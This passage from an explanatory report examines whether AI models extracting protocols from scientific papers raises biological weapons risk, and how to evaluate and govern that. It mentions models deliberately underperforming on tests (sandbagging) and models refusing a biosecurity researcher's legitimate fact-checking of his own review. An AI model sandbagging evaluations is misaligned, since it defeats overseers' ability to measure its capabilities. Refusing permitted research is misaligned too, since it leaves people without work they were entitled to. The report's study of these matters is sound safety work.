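| With models, against internet only | 5.2% against 6.6% | Over 17% against about 5% |

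The type of task is probably the main reason. In a written test, a participant can get a question right by copying the model's correct answer. In the laboratory, the participant has to understand the answer, choose the materials, carry out the step and recognise whether it worked, and failure at any of these stages can cancel the benefit of good advice.

Expert-written questions also make the task easier for novices, because they already use the right technical terms and a participant can paste them into a chatbot. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices in a laboratory may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. LLM use varied widely among their participants, but those who used LLMs most did no better at growing cells.

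The long time limit may also have narrowed the gap. A person with 90 minutes and a search engine may never find an obscure answer, but over eight weeks they can watch videos, fail and try again. People with models succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average, which is consistent with models helping partly by saving time. With a stricter deadline, the same help might have produced a larger difference in success.

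Differences in model generation do not explain the disagreement, since both groups could use o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and the laboratory group also gained access to GPT-5 partway through. But the models' age limits how far either result applies now. Models have improved considerably since then, and these studies do not show how much of that improvement would carry over to laboratory work.

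Neither study measures extraction on its own. The laboratory group was not assigned a paper, and the researchers did not compare the models' instructions with a source. A participant might have followed a protocol from a website, one that a chatbot produced from its training data, or a mixture of the two. Most of the written questions did not involve extracting a protocol either.

One of the computer-based tasks came closer. Zhang and colleagues gave participants a published paper and asked them to solve a set of problems based on it. Novices with only the internet scored 0.582 and those with models scored 0.534, a difference that was not statistically significant. This was the only one of the eight sets in which access to models brought no gain. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models could add less because participants already had the paper and needed to interpret literature rather than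 find it.

If that explanation is right, models help novices more by finding the relevant source than by reading it for them. But the evidence is thin, since it comes from a single task with about 15 participants. The researchers also accidentally left part of the prompt out of the version given to humans, some models refused to answer, and the models did not automatically receive the paper. A fair test would give everyone the same harmless paper, let only some of them use a model to extract the protocol, and ideally then have all of them carry it out.

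### Who gains most from accurate extraction?

Complete novices have the most to learn from an extracted protocol but are the least able to use it. In the laboratory trial, models frequently recommended incorrect materials, and people without training had little basis for questioning those recommendations. Prior biology experience did not clearly change how much the models helped, but Hong and colleagues could test this on only one task, and almost everyone in the trial was a beginner, so the result cannot be extended to trained people.

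A specialist can correct errors and fill gaps from experience, as the cancer biology teams often had to. But specialists can also get most of the same information by reading the papers themselves, so extraction mainly saves them time. It may save them a lot of time when the information is spread over many papers, or over figures like those that took chemists hours to record.

The largest gain from extraction may go to people between novices and specialists, such as scientists trained in a neighbouring field. They have laboratory skills and can recognise a bad result, but they don't know the literature or its vocabulary. In one small example, a Transformer reporter with a doctorate in neuroscience got lost in a database entry for a protein she had once studied. A chatbot could explain the terms, but she still thought that doing anything with them would be exhausting. No trial has yet shown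 that this group gains the most.

OpenAI's early study of 100 people is one of the few to compare levels of training directly. Fifty biologists with doctorates and 50 students completed written planning tasks, some with GPT-4 and some with only the internet. Access to the model raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, but the pattern is consistent with trained people getting more out of the same advice.

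Evidence from the laboratory is even scarcer. METR describes trials with expert teams as substantially harder to run than trials with novices, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in original research is difficult to define. A study of trained people repeating an established, harmless procedure from a neighbouring field would avoid the difficulty of defining success. It would also test extraction better, because the participants would already know how to use the equipment, so a failure would be more likely to result from a wrong or missing value.

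The risk also depends on intent. The United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, as Transformer notes, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Most people who could use an accurately extracted protocol do not want to harm anyone. A small gain for trained people could still matter if it reached one of the few who want to cause harm, and a trial that measures average success would not detect it.

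## Testing hazardous extraction without creating a hazard

No public study appears to have measured how accurately AI models extract hazardous protocols from papers. Governments and developers test models on dangerous biology and chemistry and keep some of the results confidential. The results they publish mostly cover whether a model can answer factual questions, write a protocol or explain a failed experiment.

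If a model passes a direct test, the evaluator is left with a well-organized version of a hazardous procedure that may be easier to use than the original paper. The surest way to check the procedure would be to carry it out, which may be illegal. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* points out that making parts of a biological weapon to demonstrate uplift would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. A Microsoft team used software to design altered DNA sequences and test the screening of DNA orders. It made none of the sequences, having been warned that doing so might look like weapons development.

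### What existing tests measure

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) is the broadest public account of government testing. It draws on two years of work with more than 30 AI systems.

| Test | Experts | Best models by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended biology questions | 38% | About 61% |
| Troubleshooting biology experiments | 44% | About 83% |
| Troubleshooting from photographs | 42% to 64%, depending on the task | Above the experts since mid-2025 |
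| Writing a protocol | Several hours of work | Feasible protocols since late 2024 |

The institute reports the first two model results as relative gains over the experts, of up to 60% and almost 90%. The percentages shown are approximate conversions of those gains.

Protocol writing comes closest to extraction. The model writes instructions for a dual-use procedure, and LLM judges score them from 1 to 10. A score below 5 means at least one essential component is missing. The institute also carried out some of the protocols in a laboratory to validate the scores.

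A good score on a test of protocol writing is weak evidence that a model reads papers well. If the model can write a feasible protocol from memory, it doesn't need the paper, and extraction adds little to the danger of that procedure. Extraction matters more for procedures the model knows poorly, such as recent or obscure ones, and the test doesn't measure how well the model would handle those with the paper in front of it.

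In another test, AI agents had to design plasmids, small rings of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. Given a general description, the agents could find the necessary sequences in online databases, but they struggled to finish the design and made errors such as joining sequences in the wrong order. The test covers finding and assembling information, which extraction also requires, but the agents used databases with a fixed format rather than papers.

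### Anthropic's two thresholds

Developers publish their own results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic sorts chemical and biological risk by two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2.

A model meets CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon. *CB Threat Models*, a page of public notes on Anthropic's policy, gives an undergraduate science or engineering degree as an example of such a background. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a model now meets CB-2 if it could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new chemical or biological weapon. The earlier wording referred to helping expert-backed teams with moderate resources. Anthropic calls the change a clarification.

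CB-1 is the relevant threshold for extraction from published papers, because an AI system can't extract a procedure for a weapon that nobody has made before.

Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Opus 5.5, its leading model as of September, as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. The CB-1 classification is a precaution. The company wrote of Claude Mythos 5.1, a slightly earlier model, that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes CB-1, and it deploys both models with safeguards as if they did. The CB-2 judgment rests partly on tests by human experts, who found that Opus 5.5 struggled to produce new ideas and made scientific errors that users without the relevant expertise missed. The model also sometimes misrepresented the literature because it relied on abstracts.

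An extraction test would detect that last weakness, because a model that reads only the abstract will miss most of the protocol or fill it in from memory. But the finding doesn't show what Opus 5.5 would do if the user attached the whole paper.

The CB-1 evaluations in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 include the Virology Capabilities Test, the set of troubleshooting questions on which novices with LLMs outscored experts. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. The company does not seem to have used a score for reading a supplied paper in either decision.

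### Choosing a proxy and checking that it works

Evaluators can avoid most of the danger with a proxy task, a harmless task that needs the same skills as the hazardous one. Extraction from the alloy papers in *LitXBench* or from ordinary biology protocols could serve as one. The proxy should match the real task in whatever makes extraction hard. If the real procedures are spread over supplementary files, a proxy with everything in one methods section will make models look better at the real task than they are. A proxy that depends on drawn molecules will understate their ability if the real task doesn't.

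A proxy task can mislead even when it resembles the real one. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), at RAND, tested how well seven models used biological design software. One task was to redesign a protein, either green fluorescent protein, which laboratories use as a harmless marker, or a protein from the influenza virus. The models' reliability depended on the protein. Adding biological detail to the prompt generally helped with the fluorescent protein, but it appeared to make many models do worse on the influenza protein. A test using only the fluorescent protein would have wrongly suggested that the added detail helps with both. The study tested models' use of software, so it doesn't show how large such errors would be when models extract protocols from papers.

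To check whether proxy scores predict performance on real hazardous tasks, a government body or another authorised institution could keep a small restricted set of real tasks and run several models on both the proxy and the restricted set. Suppose six models score between 50% and 90% on the proxy, and each scores about eight points lower on the restricted set. Evaluators could then test the next model on the proxy alone and subtract eight points to estimate its restricted score. If the gap ranged from zero to thirty points, they could infer little about any one model from its proxy score.

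The size of the gap between scores on the two sets matters more than how strongly the scores correlate. Newer models are better at almost everything, so even an unrelated test, such as spelling, might rank them in the right order. Evaluators would have to remeasure the gap periodically, because a new generation of models may improve faster on one set than on the other.

### Separating reading from memory

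An evaluator can stop a model from answering from memory by using papers published after its training data ends, but few such papers are available. Claude Opus 5 came out in July 2026 with knowledge up to May, so anyone testing it on release had about two months of papers to choose from. Those papers can't be relied on to test the next model, because its training data may include them. Even a new paper may contain material the model has already seen, since some papers circulate earlier as preprints and many use old procedures.

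Evaluators need to test the model both with the paper (open-book) and without it (closed-book). In the closed-book test, the model gets a description of the experiment but no paper or search tool. The difference between the two results shows what the paper contributed.

Take 20 new papers on the heat treatment of alloys. Metallurgists pick ten critical fields in each, such as the annealing temperature and the holding time, which makes 200 fields in all. An imaginary model gets these results:

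| | Right with the paper | Wrong with the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the paper | 56 | 4 |
| Wrong without the paper | 128 | 12 |

Without the paper, the model gets 60 of 200 fields right (30%), from memory or by guessing. With the paper, it gets 184 right (92%), a gain of 62 percentage points.

That difference shrinks when the model already knows many of the answers. If it had known 170 of the 200 values, the paper could have added at most 15 points. It helps to also report the share of unknown values that the model gets right once it has the paper, which here is 128 of 140, or 91%. The four values that the model got right without the paper but wrong with it are also worth checking, since those errors may come from a misread table.

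With harmless papers, the evaluator can also change some values in a copy of the paper, for example a holding time from 20 hours to 23. A model that still answers 20 either isn't reading the value from the page or is silently correcting it.

### People with the same papers

A model's accuracy of 92% would matter less if a student with the same papers got 95% than if the student got 40%, so the evaluator needs a human comparison group. The group should have the same papers and a search engine but no AI model, and the evaluator should switch off AI-written summaries in the search results. Its members should resemble the people the evaluator is worried about, which for CB-1 means people with some technical education but no specialist training. The evaluator should also record how long they take.

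The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol compared with a group that had only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the ratio of the groups' success rates was smaller than 4.7. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the group with models would have. If half of the internet group had succeeded, about 82% would have with a model.

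Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a similar trial on planning. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and biodefence experts graded the plans. Those with Claude 4 models scored much higher than the internet-only group and made substantially fewer critical errors. Neither trial gave all participants the same source document, so neither can distinguish extracting information from finding or recalling it.

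A third group, given both the papers and a model, would show how much of the model's ability users can draw on. That share can be small. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Hindustan Times reports scores of 55% to 61% for the latest models working alone and 28% for novices using LLMs. Some of the gap arises because the novices mostly had older models. But people also ask poor questions and reject good answers, which a test of the model alone doesn't measure.

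### Refusals are a separate result

Models and the filters around them often block questions about dangerous biology. If an evaluator counts blocked questions as wrong answers, a capable model may score low and appear safe.

Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 tasks and gets 54 of the other 60 right. It scores 54% if refusals count as failures and 90% if they are excluded. The 54% is what users get while the safeguards hold. The 90% is closer to what the model can do, though it may be too high if the model refused the hardest tasks.

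Lee and colleagues tested models with questions about choosing biological software. Many models scored at or near 80% when the question simply described a function. Accuracy fell when the question set out a biological scenario, and refusals and filter blocks were common on those questions. Models that answered nearly everything also did noticeably worse on the scenarios, so refusals can't explain the whole fall.

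The cleanest way to measure a model's ability is to test a version without the extra safeguards, as Anthropic does in its own evaluations. Anthropic also releases one model at two levels of protection, Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved users, so refusal rates can be quite different even when the abilities are the same. Outside evaluators seldom have access to a less protected version. They can still use harmless proxies, which should trigger few refusals, although a filter in one of the chemistry studies blocked even a harmless dataset on nanozymes.

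Counting how often a model answers harmful requests doesn't measure how dangerous it is. The UK AI Security Institute warns that a model's compliance doesn't show whether its answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them.

A model might also fail on purpose. The institute found that some models can deliberately underperform when told to, which it calls sandbagging, but it has no evidence that they do so spontaneously. If a model did well on a harmless task but much worse on a hazardous one of the same difficulty, without refusing, the gap would be worth investigating.

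### Grading without spreading the answers

Experts should decide which fields are critical before they see any output. If they decide afterward, they may forgive a mistake in an otherwise impressive record. Two experts should work independently, and the evaluator should report how often they disagreed. An LLM can grade the remaining fields and flag doubtful cases.

An average score can rise substantially before anyone has a usable protocol. In Anthropic's tests of its Mythos and Opus models, as reported by Hindustan Times, biologists with doctorates wrote better protocols for complex virology experiments with a model than with only the internet, but every protocol contained critical errors that would have made the experiment fail. An evaluator who reported only the average would have recorded a clear gain, even though counting usable protocols would have shown no improvement.

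The answer key for a hazardous procedure is itself dangerous because it holds the correct values and marks the ones that matter most, which the paper might not do. The model's correct answers are just as sensitive. Both should stay on a secure system with a short list of authorised users, and the evaluator should delete the outputs once the experts have graded them. If the model runs on a company's servers, every prompt sends test items to that company, so the evaluator needs an agreement on who may log or read them. Without one, the items may end up in a later model's training data.

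Publishing the results needs the same care, because readers would learn where to look from a table showing which papers or fields a model got right. The UK AI Security Institute withholds the details of its high-risk tasks and reports results for anonymised tasks. An extraction study could likewise publish only totals for the whole set.

Answer keys contain mistakes, as the alloy benchmark's did, and outsiders can't find them if the test is secret. A second authorised institution could regrade a sample. The evaluator could also publish the harmless version in full, with its prompts, scoring code and answer key, so that anyone could check the method, though not the restricted result.

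### How many papers are enough?

In the alloy example, the imaginary model got 184 of 200 critical fields right, or 92%. If the errors were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 87% to 95%, using Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions.

But the 200 fields come from only 20 papers, and errors within a paper tend to cluster. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, here written *ρ*. At zero, the errors fall without regard to the paper, and at one, each paper is either all right or all wrong. With *m* fields per paper, the correlation inflates the variance by

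1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

For ten fields and a correlation of 0.2, this comes to 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The 200 fields therefore carry only as much information as about 71 independent ones (200/2.8), and the interval widens to about 83% to 96%.

Taking more fields from the same papers hardly helps. With a correlation of 0.2, 20 papers can't provide more information than 100 independent fields, however many fields the experts mark. Running the model ten times on each paper, as the institute does with most of its tasks, shows how much its answers vary but doesn't add papers. A hundred papers with ten fields each would narrow the interval to about 89% to 94%, if accuracy stayed at 92%.

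Accuracy is lower for complete protocols, which matter more. The model's 16 errors could all be in two papers, which would leave 18 of the 20 protocols (90%) free of critical errors, or in 16 different papers, which would leave four (20%). If the experts find errors in six papers, 14 protocols (70%) are fully correct, with an interval from about 48% to 85%. A developer could truthfully describe that result as either "92% accurate" or "somewhere between half and most protocols correct".

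Evaluators will want to keep restricted tests small, but even a set of 20 hazardous papers, which may be more than anyone wants to assemble, would give only a rough answer. This is another reason to do most of the testing on proxies and use the restricted set only to check the proxies.

### What score should trigger action?

No study supports a particular cut-off. Any cut-off would have to depend on how many critical fields the procedure has, who is using the model and what they could do without it.

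The trigger should probably combine an absolute level of performance with a lead over the comparison group. A small test measures both imprecisely. If people got eight of the 20 alloy protocols fully right and the model got 14, the model would lead by 30 percentage points. If we treat the two sets of results as independent samples, they are compatible with a true lead of anywhere from roughly zero to 54 points.

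Evaluators then have to decide what to do when a test is inconclusive. One rule is to act only if the test shows that the model has crossed the capability threshold. Under that rule, a small or poorly designed test favours the developer, because an unclear result leads to no action. The news site gentic.news criticises current practice on these grounds, saying that gaps in measurement push decisions towards "not crossed", and proposes intermediate warning levels. The other rule is to act unless the test shows that the model is below the threshold. Anthropic reasoned this way in 2025, when it added protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training.

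The second rule makes more sense for severe harms and gives developers a reason to pay for larger tests, but it also hinders legitimate users. Stephen Turner, a biosecurity researcher at the University of Virginia, asked a group of Claude agents to check the facts in his own review of the field. This worked well at first, but then nearly every model he tried refused, and he finished by hand. Turner attributes the refusals to the subject matter in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026).

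Graded responses would keep that cost down. A proxy score well above the human baseline could lead to a restricted test, and a high score on that test could lead to temporary safeguards and a trial with people. The safeguards should be in place before the trial ends, because newer models may appear while it is running, as they did during Active Site's trial. Evaluators should write down the score that would trigger each response before they see the results.

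High scores can also stop being informative. *Section 2*, a page of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes the model as saturating many of Anthropic's concrete evaluations, so the verdict depended on judgement. An extraction test would have the same problem if its papers were too easy.

### How far are the scores from real risk?

Turner's review is mostly about what biosecurity evaluations measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. The objection applies fully to extraction, because a score for reading papers does not measure whether anyone wants to cause harm, can get the materials or can do the laboratory work. Two models with the same score could add very different amounts of danger, and there are no published data for converting a score into an estimate of that danger.

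A test can be useful without estimating the risk. If a model reads papers no better than the people who would use it, extraction is unlikely to add much danger, whatever those people intend. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one, as long as the evaluator gave the model good tools and enough attempts. A high score shows only that one obstacle has shrunk and that the next one is worth testing.

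Trials with people come closer to real conditions, though they still use willing volunteers and harmless materials. Anthropic calls its written trials imperfect proxies because they leave out tacit knowledge, access to materials and persistence. The laboratory trial with 153 novices included the practical work, and its result was far less alarming than the written scores. Active Site plans to publish a follow-up later this year.

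Evidence from actual misuse has different weaknesses. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* covers five cases in which the company banned working scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development. Anthropic said the cases are evidence of what the models can do, but that it could not assert that the scientists intended harm or show that anyone would use the capability to develop a weapon. Such cases also include only users the company noticed.

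Turner's objection is therefore right about what a benchmark can prove, but it is a weaker argument against running one, because tests of memory, protocol writing and troubleshooting already inform decisions about safeguards. An extraction test would be no further from real-world risk than those tests, and it would replace a guess about what models can do when given a paper.

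## Rules for publishing papers and sharing data

Journals, preprint servers and data repositories decide what to release and who can see it, but they can't control what readers do with their copies. They can review papers before publication or restrict sensitive data to approved users, and AI developers can leave hazardous material out of training. All of these measures make work harder for honest researchers. Whether they are justified depends partly on whether AI systems add anything to what is already published.

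### The argument that the papers are already public

In April 2026, biosecurity experts who test AI companies' models told the New York Times that several chatbots had given them detailed information about turning pathogens into weapons. According to SFist, a San Francisco news site that summarised the article, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected publicly available information and did not enable real-world harm. The companies acknowledged continuing risks and said they were strengthening their safeguards.

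This argument works well for a procedure that a single open-access paper describes in full, because a reader who has the paper gains little from a copy of its contents. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues in a footnote that if a model can find harmful information with a search tool, it probably offers limited uplift, because a person could use the same tool.

Public information can still be out of reach for people who lack the training to find the relevant papers and combine them. A beginner may not know what to search for. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, said one chatbot he tested was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". His experience is weak evidence of uplift, because he is an expert and his test, like the 2023 MIT exercise, did not compare the chatbot with ordinary search.

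The heads of two of the companies have since described the risk in terms closer to the critics'. In June 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes the letter as warning of a real possibility that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons will "meaningfully erode". This is compatible with the companies' reply, which was about particular answers, while the letter is about where AI is heading. But the warning would make little sense if publication alone had already put that knowledge within everyone's reach.

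A trial could test these claims. Researchers would choose a harmless procedure scattered across several papers and ask four groups of novices to write it out. Two groups would receive the papers and two would have to find them, and one group in each pair would have an AI model. The table shows the percentage of participants who produce a correct protocol in each of three hypothetical outcomes.

| What the model adds | Find papers, no model | Find papers, with model | Given papers, no model | Given papers, with model |
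|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Help with finding | 20% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Help with finding and reading | 20% | 70% | 50% | 70% |

The first row would support the companies, and the other two their critics. The little evidence so far fits the second row best, because novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues did no better with models on the one task that came with a paper. That task was too small and flawed to settle the question.

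Publishers would still have reason for concern under the first row. If a model adds nothing to a paper, any danger comes from the paper itself, and withholding new papers would protect as much as it did before chatbots existed. Under the other two rows, a procedure that was once hard to assemble because it was scattered across papers may now be easier to put together. An editor who judges each paper alone could then miss what it adds to papers already in print.

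### Review before publication

Journal editors faced this problem long before language models. Park reported in *New standards for publication of sensitive research* that in February 2003 a group of 32 editors urged their colleagues to withhold data that could help someone develop biological weapons. They also wanted papers to keep enough detail for other scientists to check the results, but an editor may be unable to do both when the method is hazardous.

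The conflict became public in 2011, when two teams submitted papers on how avian influenza might spread between mammals. That December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended publishing the main findings without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. Critics objected that public health laboratories needed those details to watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication, partly because nobody had a workable way to give the details only to people with a legitimate need. In March, the board supported publishing revised versions, though its members were divided over one of them, and both papers appeared later that year.

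The US government had meanwhile begun to intervene while research was still under way. *New Policy on Mitigating Risks of Bio Research* (Aftergood, 2012) described a policy covering federally funded work on 15 agents and toxins. If a review found the risk too high, officials could classify the research or end its funding. By mid-2016, more than a decade after creating the board, the government had asked it to review only six finished manuscripts. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) still described balancing openness with limits on sensitive results as difficult.

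The influenza case shows how hard it is to withhold details from even two high-profile papers. It is less useful for judging a procedure scattered across 20 ordinary papers, none of which the board would have seen.

### Current US policy

Under an executive order of May 2025, new restrictions on dangerous biological research were due within months. In September, Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines had passed without a new policy. The U.S. Government released the replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes biological agents more dangerous, and for some research abroad. An independent body reviews proposals that might fall under the ban.

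Its rules on publication are much weaker. The policy suggests that journals consider setting up review procedures for potentially dangerous work, and that editors could review such work more strictly than in ordinary peer review. Authors must describe their precautions and the status of their institution's review if a journal asks, but journals are not required to ask. The plan for limiting a project's risks can include telling publishers about the work before submission. ASPR (2026), the federal preparedness agency, states on its page about the policy that the government does not intend to impede publication.

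The policy applies to research with biological agents, so it would not cover someone who used AI to assemble a procedure from existing papers. It allows purely computational research unless the work involves a country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. Some of these rules could change, since the White House will convene a group to monitor AI in biology and agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance.

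Reviewing research before it begins has an advantage over reviewing a manuscript because no results exist yet to suppress. But a ban can stop useful work. Infectious disease experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) warn that the new restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

The administrative burden is also uneven. US institutions that propose potentially dangerous work with federal money need a review committee of at least five qualified members without conflicts of interest. A large university can probably find them among its staff, while a small college may have to look elsewhere. *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 25 countries have a formal system for overseeing dual-use research. If journals demanded proof of institutional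 review, scientists in other countries could have trouble publishing even harmless work.

### Screening preprints with a language model

Preprint servers, which post papers before peer review, are a weak point in any system based on journals, because an author can avoid a strict journal by posting the paper there instead. *Biosecurity Dual Use Screening*, a proposal on an online forum, quotes Richard Sever, co-founder of the biology server bioRxiv, as saying that checking "already happens to an extent". But Sharma and colleagues say bioRxiv has not meaningfully updated its dual-use policy since generative AI became common.

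They tested whether a language model could help, using only the titles and abstracts of 52,713 preprints posted on bioRxiv in 2024 and 2025. A keyword search for controlled agents and related terms kept 2,361, or 4.5%. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, then scored the 1,000 most recent of these from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine criteria covered categories of dual-use research, three covered pathogens with pandemic potential, and five covered the amount of sensitive technical detail. The model scored each paper three times, with the criteria in a different order each time, and the researchers flagged a paper if its average on any criterion was at least 3.

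| Type of criterion | Papers flagged out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Dual-use research | 114 |
| Pandemic potential | 142 |
| Sensitive technical detail | 53 |
| At least one of these | 232 |

The 23.2% figure is the share of screened keyword matches that the model flagged, not the share of all bioRxiv preprints. If the model flagged the remaining keyword matches at the same rate, the total would be about 550 papers, or roughly 1% of the original collection. That is about five papers a week, few enough for people to check by hand. The estimate assumes that the most recent papers resemble the rest, and it leaves out any hazardous paper without a listed keyword.

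The validation is limited. As controls, Sharma and colleagues scored 500 bioRxiv papers that the keyword search had rejected and 500 random preprints from a server that mainly covers physics, mathematics and computer science. Their average scores were 0.020 and 0.001, compared with 1.162 for the screened papers. This suggests the model could recognise the subject, but distinguishing dangerous papers from harmless ones on the same subject is much harder. A better control would be papers that covered the same pathogens but that experts had judged harmless. The researchers also showed that the scores differed from random guessing, but a program that gave every paper a zero would pass that test.

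The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b gave the screened papers an average score of 0.19, about a sixth of GPT-4.1's. GPT-4.1's own scores were not very consistent across its three runs. The researchers measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Eight of the 17 criteria reached 0.67, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions, and none reached 0.80, the standard for reliable ones. Four of the five criteria for technical detail, which are the most relevant to whether a reader could extract a protocol, fell below 0.67. The paper also labels some criteria differently in different tables, which makes the results for individual criteria hard to interpret.

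No large group of experts checked the flags, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. Sharma and colleagues say that a flag does not mean a paper is dangerous or its authors careless. Many flagged papers may be ordinary public health research. It is also hard to tell from an abstract whether the methods section contains a usable procedure.

A more useful screener would have to read the whole paper, including supplementary files, and judge how complete the procedure was. Protocol extraction takes the same skill, so the screener would make the same mistakes as an AI system doing extraction, including mistaking a complete protocol for an incomplete one and passing it. Its list of flagged papers would need as much protection as the detailed results of a hazardous extraction test.

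Sharma and colleagues suggest that preprint servers add checkboxes for authors to declare dual-use content, which would cost very little. Several journals tried a similar declaration between 2017 and 2019 using a free-text box, but it didn't record how anyone had assessed the risks, and it left the work entirely to authors at the time of publication. Checkboxes would make the answers easier to sort, though a careless or dishonest author could still tick the wrong one.

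Another suggestion is for journals to keep abstracts open but release detailed methods only to verified researchers. This would protect far more information, but it would also do more to hinder replication. The cancer biology replication project had to ask authors for missing details and often didn't get them. A journal with staff to handle requests might do better, but it would have to keep that service running for as long as anyone might want to repeat the work.

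### Five levels of access to biological data

The Biosecurity Data Level framework is the best-developed proposal for managed access, which means giving data only to users whose identity and purpose have been checked. A group led by the legal scholar Doni Bloomfield and the biosecurity researcher Jassi Pannu published it in *Science* in February 2026. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, a companion paper by Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), sets out the technical controls. The levels depend on what an AI model could learn from the data and are unrelated to the biosafety levels used for laboratories.

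| Level | What an AI system could learn from the data | Who gets access | Examples of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below | Everyone | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Users under managed access | Access logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | Certain traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with an accredited identity | Hardware keys and watermarks |
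| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect people, such as how easily they spread | Users with approval for a particular use | Analysis inside a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | Enhanced traits in viruses that could cause human pandemics | Users who have passed advance screening | A secure environment with stricter identity checks and tracking |

The great majority of biological data would stay at BDL-0. For BDL-3 and BDL-4 data, researchers would send their code to a secure computer and receive only results that someone had checked. Health researchers already work this way with patient records, for example through OpenSAFELY in England.

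The case for restricting data rests on early experiments with biological AI models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences. The developers of two such models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left out some viral data during training, and the models did worse on tasks involving viruses. Bloomfield and colleagues treat the levels in their framework as hypotheses, because some models can predict from sequences alone how well viruses will grow. If models can infer a trait without data that measure it directly, the framework would need to change.

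The proposal covers new data, not data already released. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out that nobody can recall high-risk data once they are on the open web. A rule for old data would burden legitimate users, while anyone with a copy could ignore it. New data are expensive to produce, so controlling them at the source may leave a malicious user without an easy substitute. Bloomfield and colleagues want researchers to assign a level before collecting data, and a committee to check the decision within a fixed time.

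They also propose an independent Pathogen Data Board to write clear rules, and a right of appeal for researchers. The rules would apply to private companies as well as government-funded scientists. These details respond to past complaints about the committees at the US National Institutes of Health that control access to some human genetic data. The committees can take months to decide, and researchers have found some of their decisions arbitrary.

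### How well do the data levels fit written protocols?

The framework fits written protocols poorly. Pannu's group is mainly trying to stop specialised biological models from learning to design dangerous viruses. She told Axios that her concern was not ordinary versions of ChatGPT and Claude, which most people would use to extract a protocol. The levels also cover only viruses, so a chemical or bacterial procedure would fall under BDL-0 whatever its risk.

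The effectiveness of technical controls depends on how people use the data. Training a model usually takes a large dataset, so download limits can slow someone down and monitoring can detect a sudden rise in activity. These controls do little against someone who needs only one protocol, which may fit on two pages and take a single ordinary-looking download. Watermarks can also fail, because turning a paper into a structured record removes most of the original wording, along with any mark hidden in it.

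Secure research environments would be even harder to adapt for protocols, because a scientist can calculate a useful average without taking the underlying data away but must take a protocol to the laboratory to use it. Bloomfield and colleagues mention that output checks could stop protocols from leaving or replace them with a harmless summary. That would make sense for a protocol generated by accident during a data analysis, but it would defeat the purpose if the researcher had asked for access because they needed the protocol.

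Identity checks, approval for a stated purpose and access logs would carry over more easily. A journal could publish the results openly and keep a few new methods in a controlled repository. This would provide the system missing in 2012, but it would offer little protection if earlier papers already described most of the method.

Restricting access to data would do the most harm in an emergency. The proposal in *Science* makes an exception for disease outbreaks, but *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post by an academic at the University of Virginia, asks whether the exception would work in time. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus openly on 10 January 2020, and vaccine developers were using such data before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. A panel would have had to lift restrictions before anyone knew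 how serious the outbreak was. The author praises the framework and treats this as a design problem. It might be better to release data automatically when the first cases of a new disease are confirmed than to wait for a committee vote.

*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), an earlier post by the same academic, argues that universities reward open publications and software, but few promotion committees would give similar credit for a controlled release of an AI tool. Someone also has to maintain the service for years. Both problems apply equally to a repository of restricted methods.

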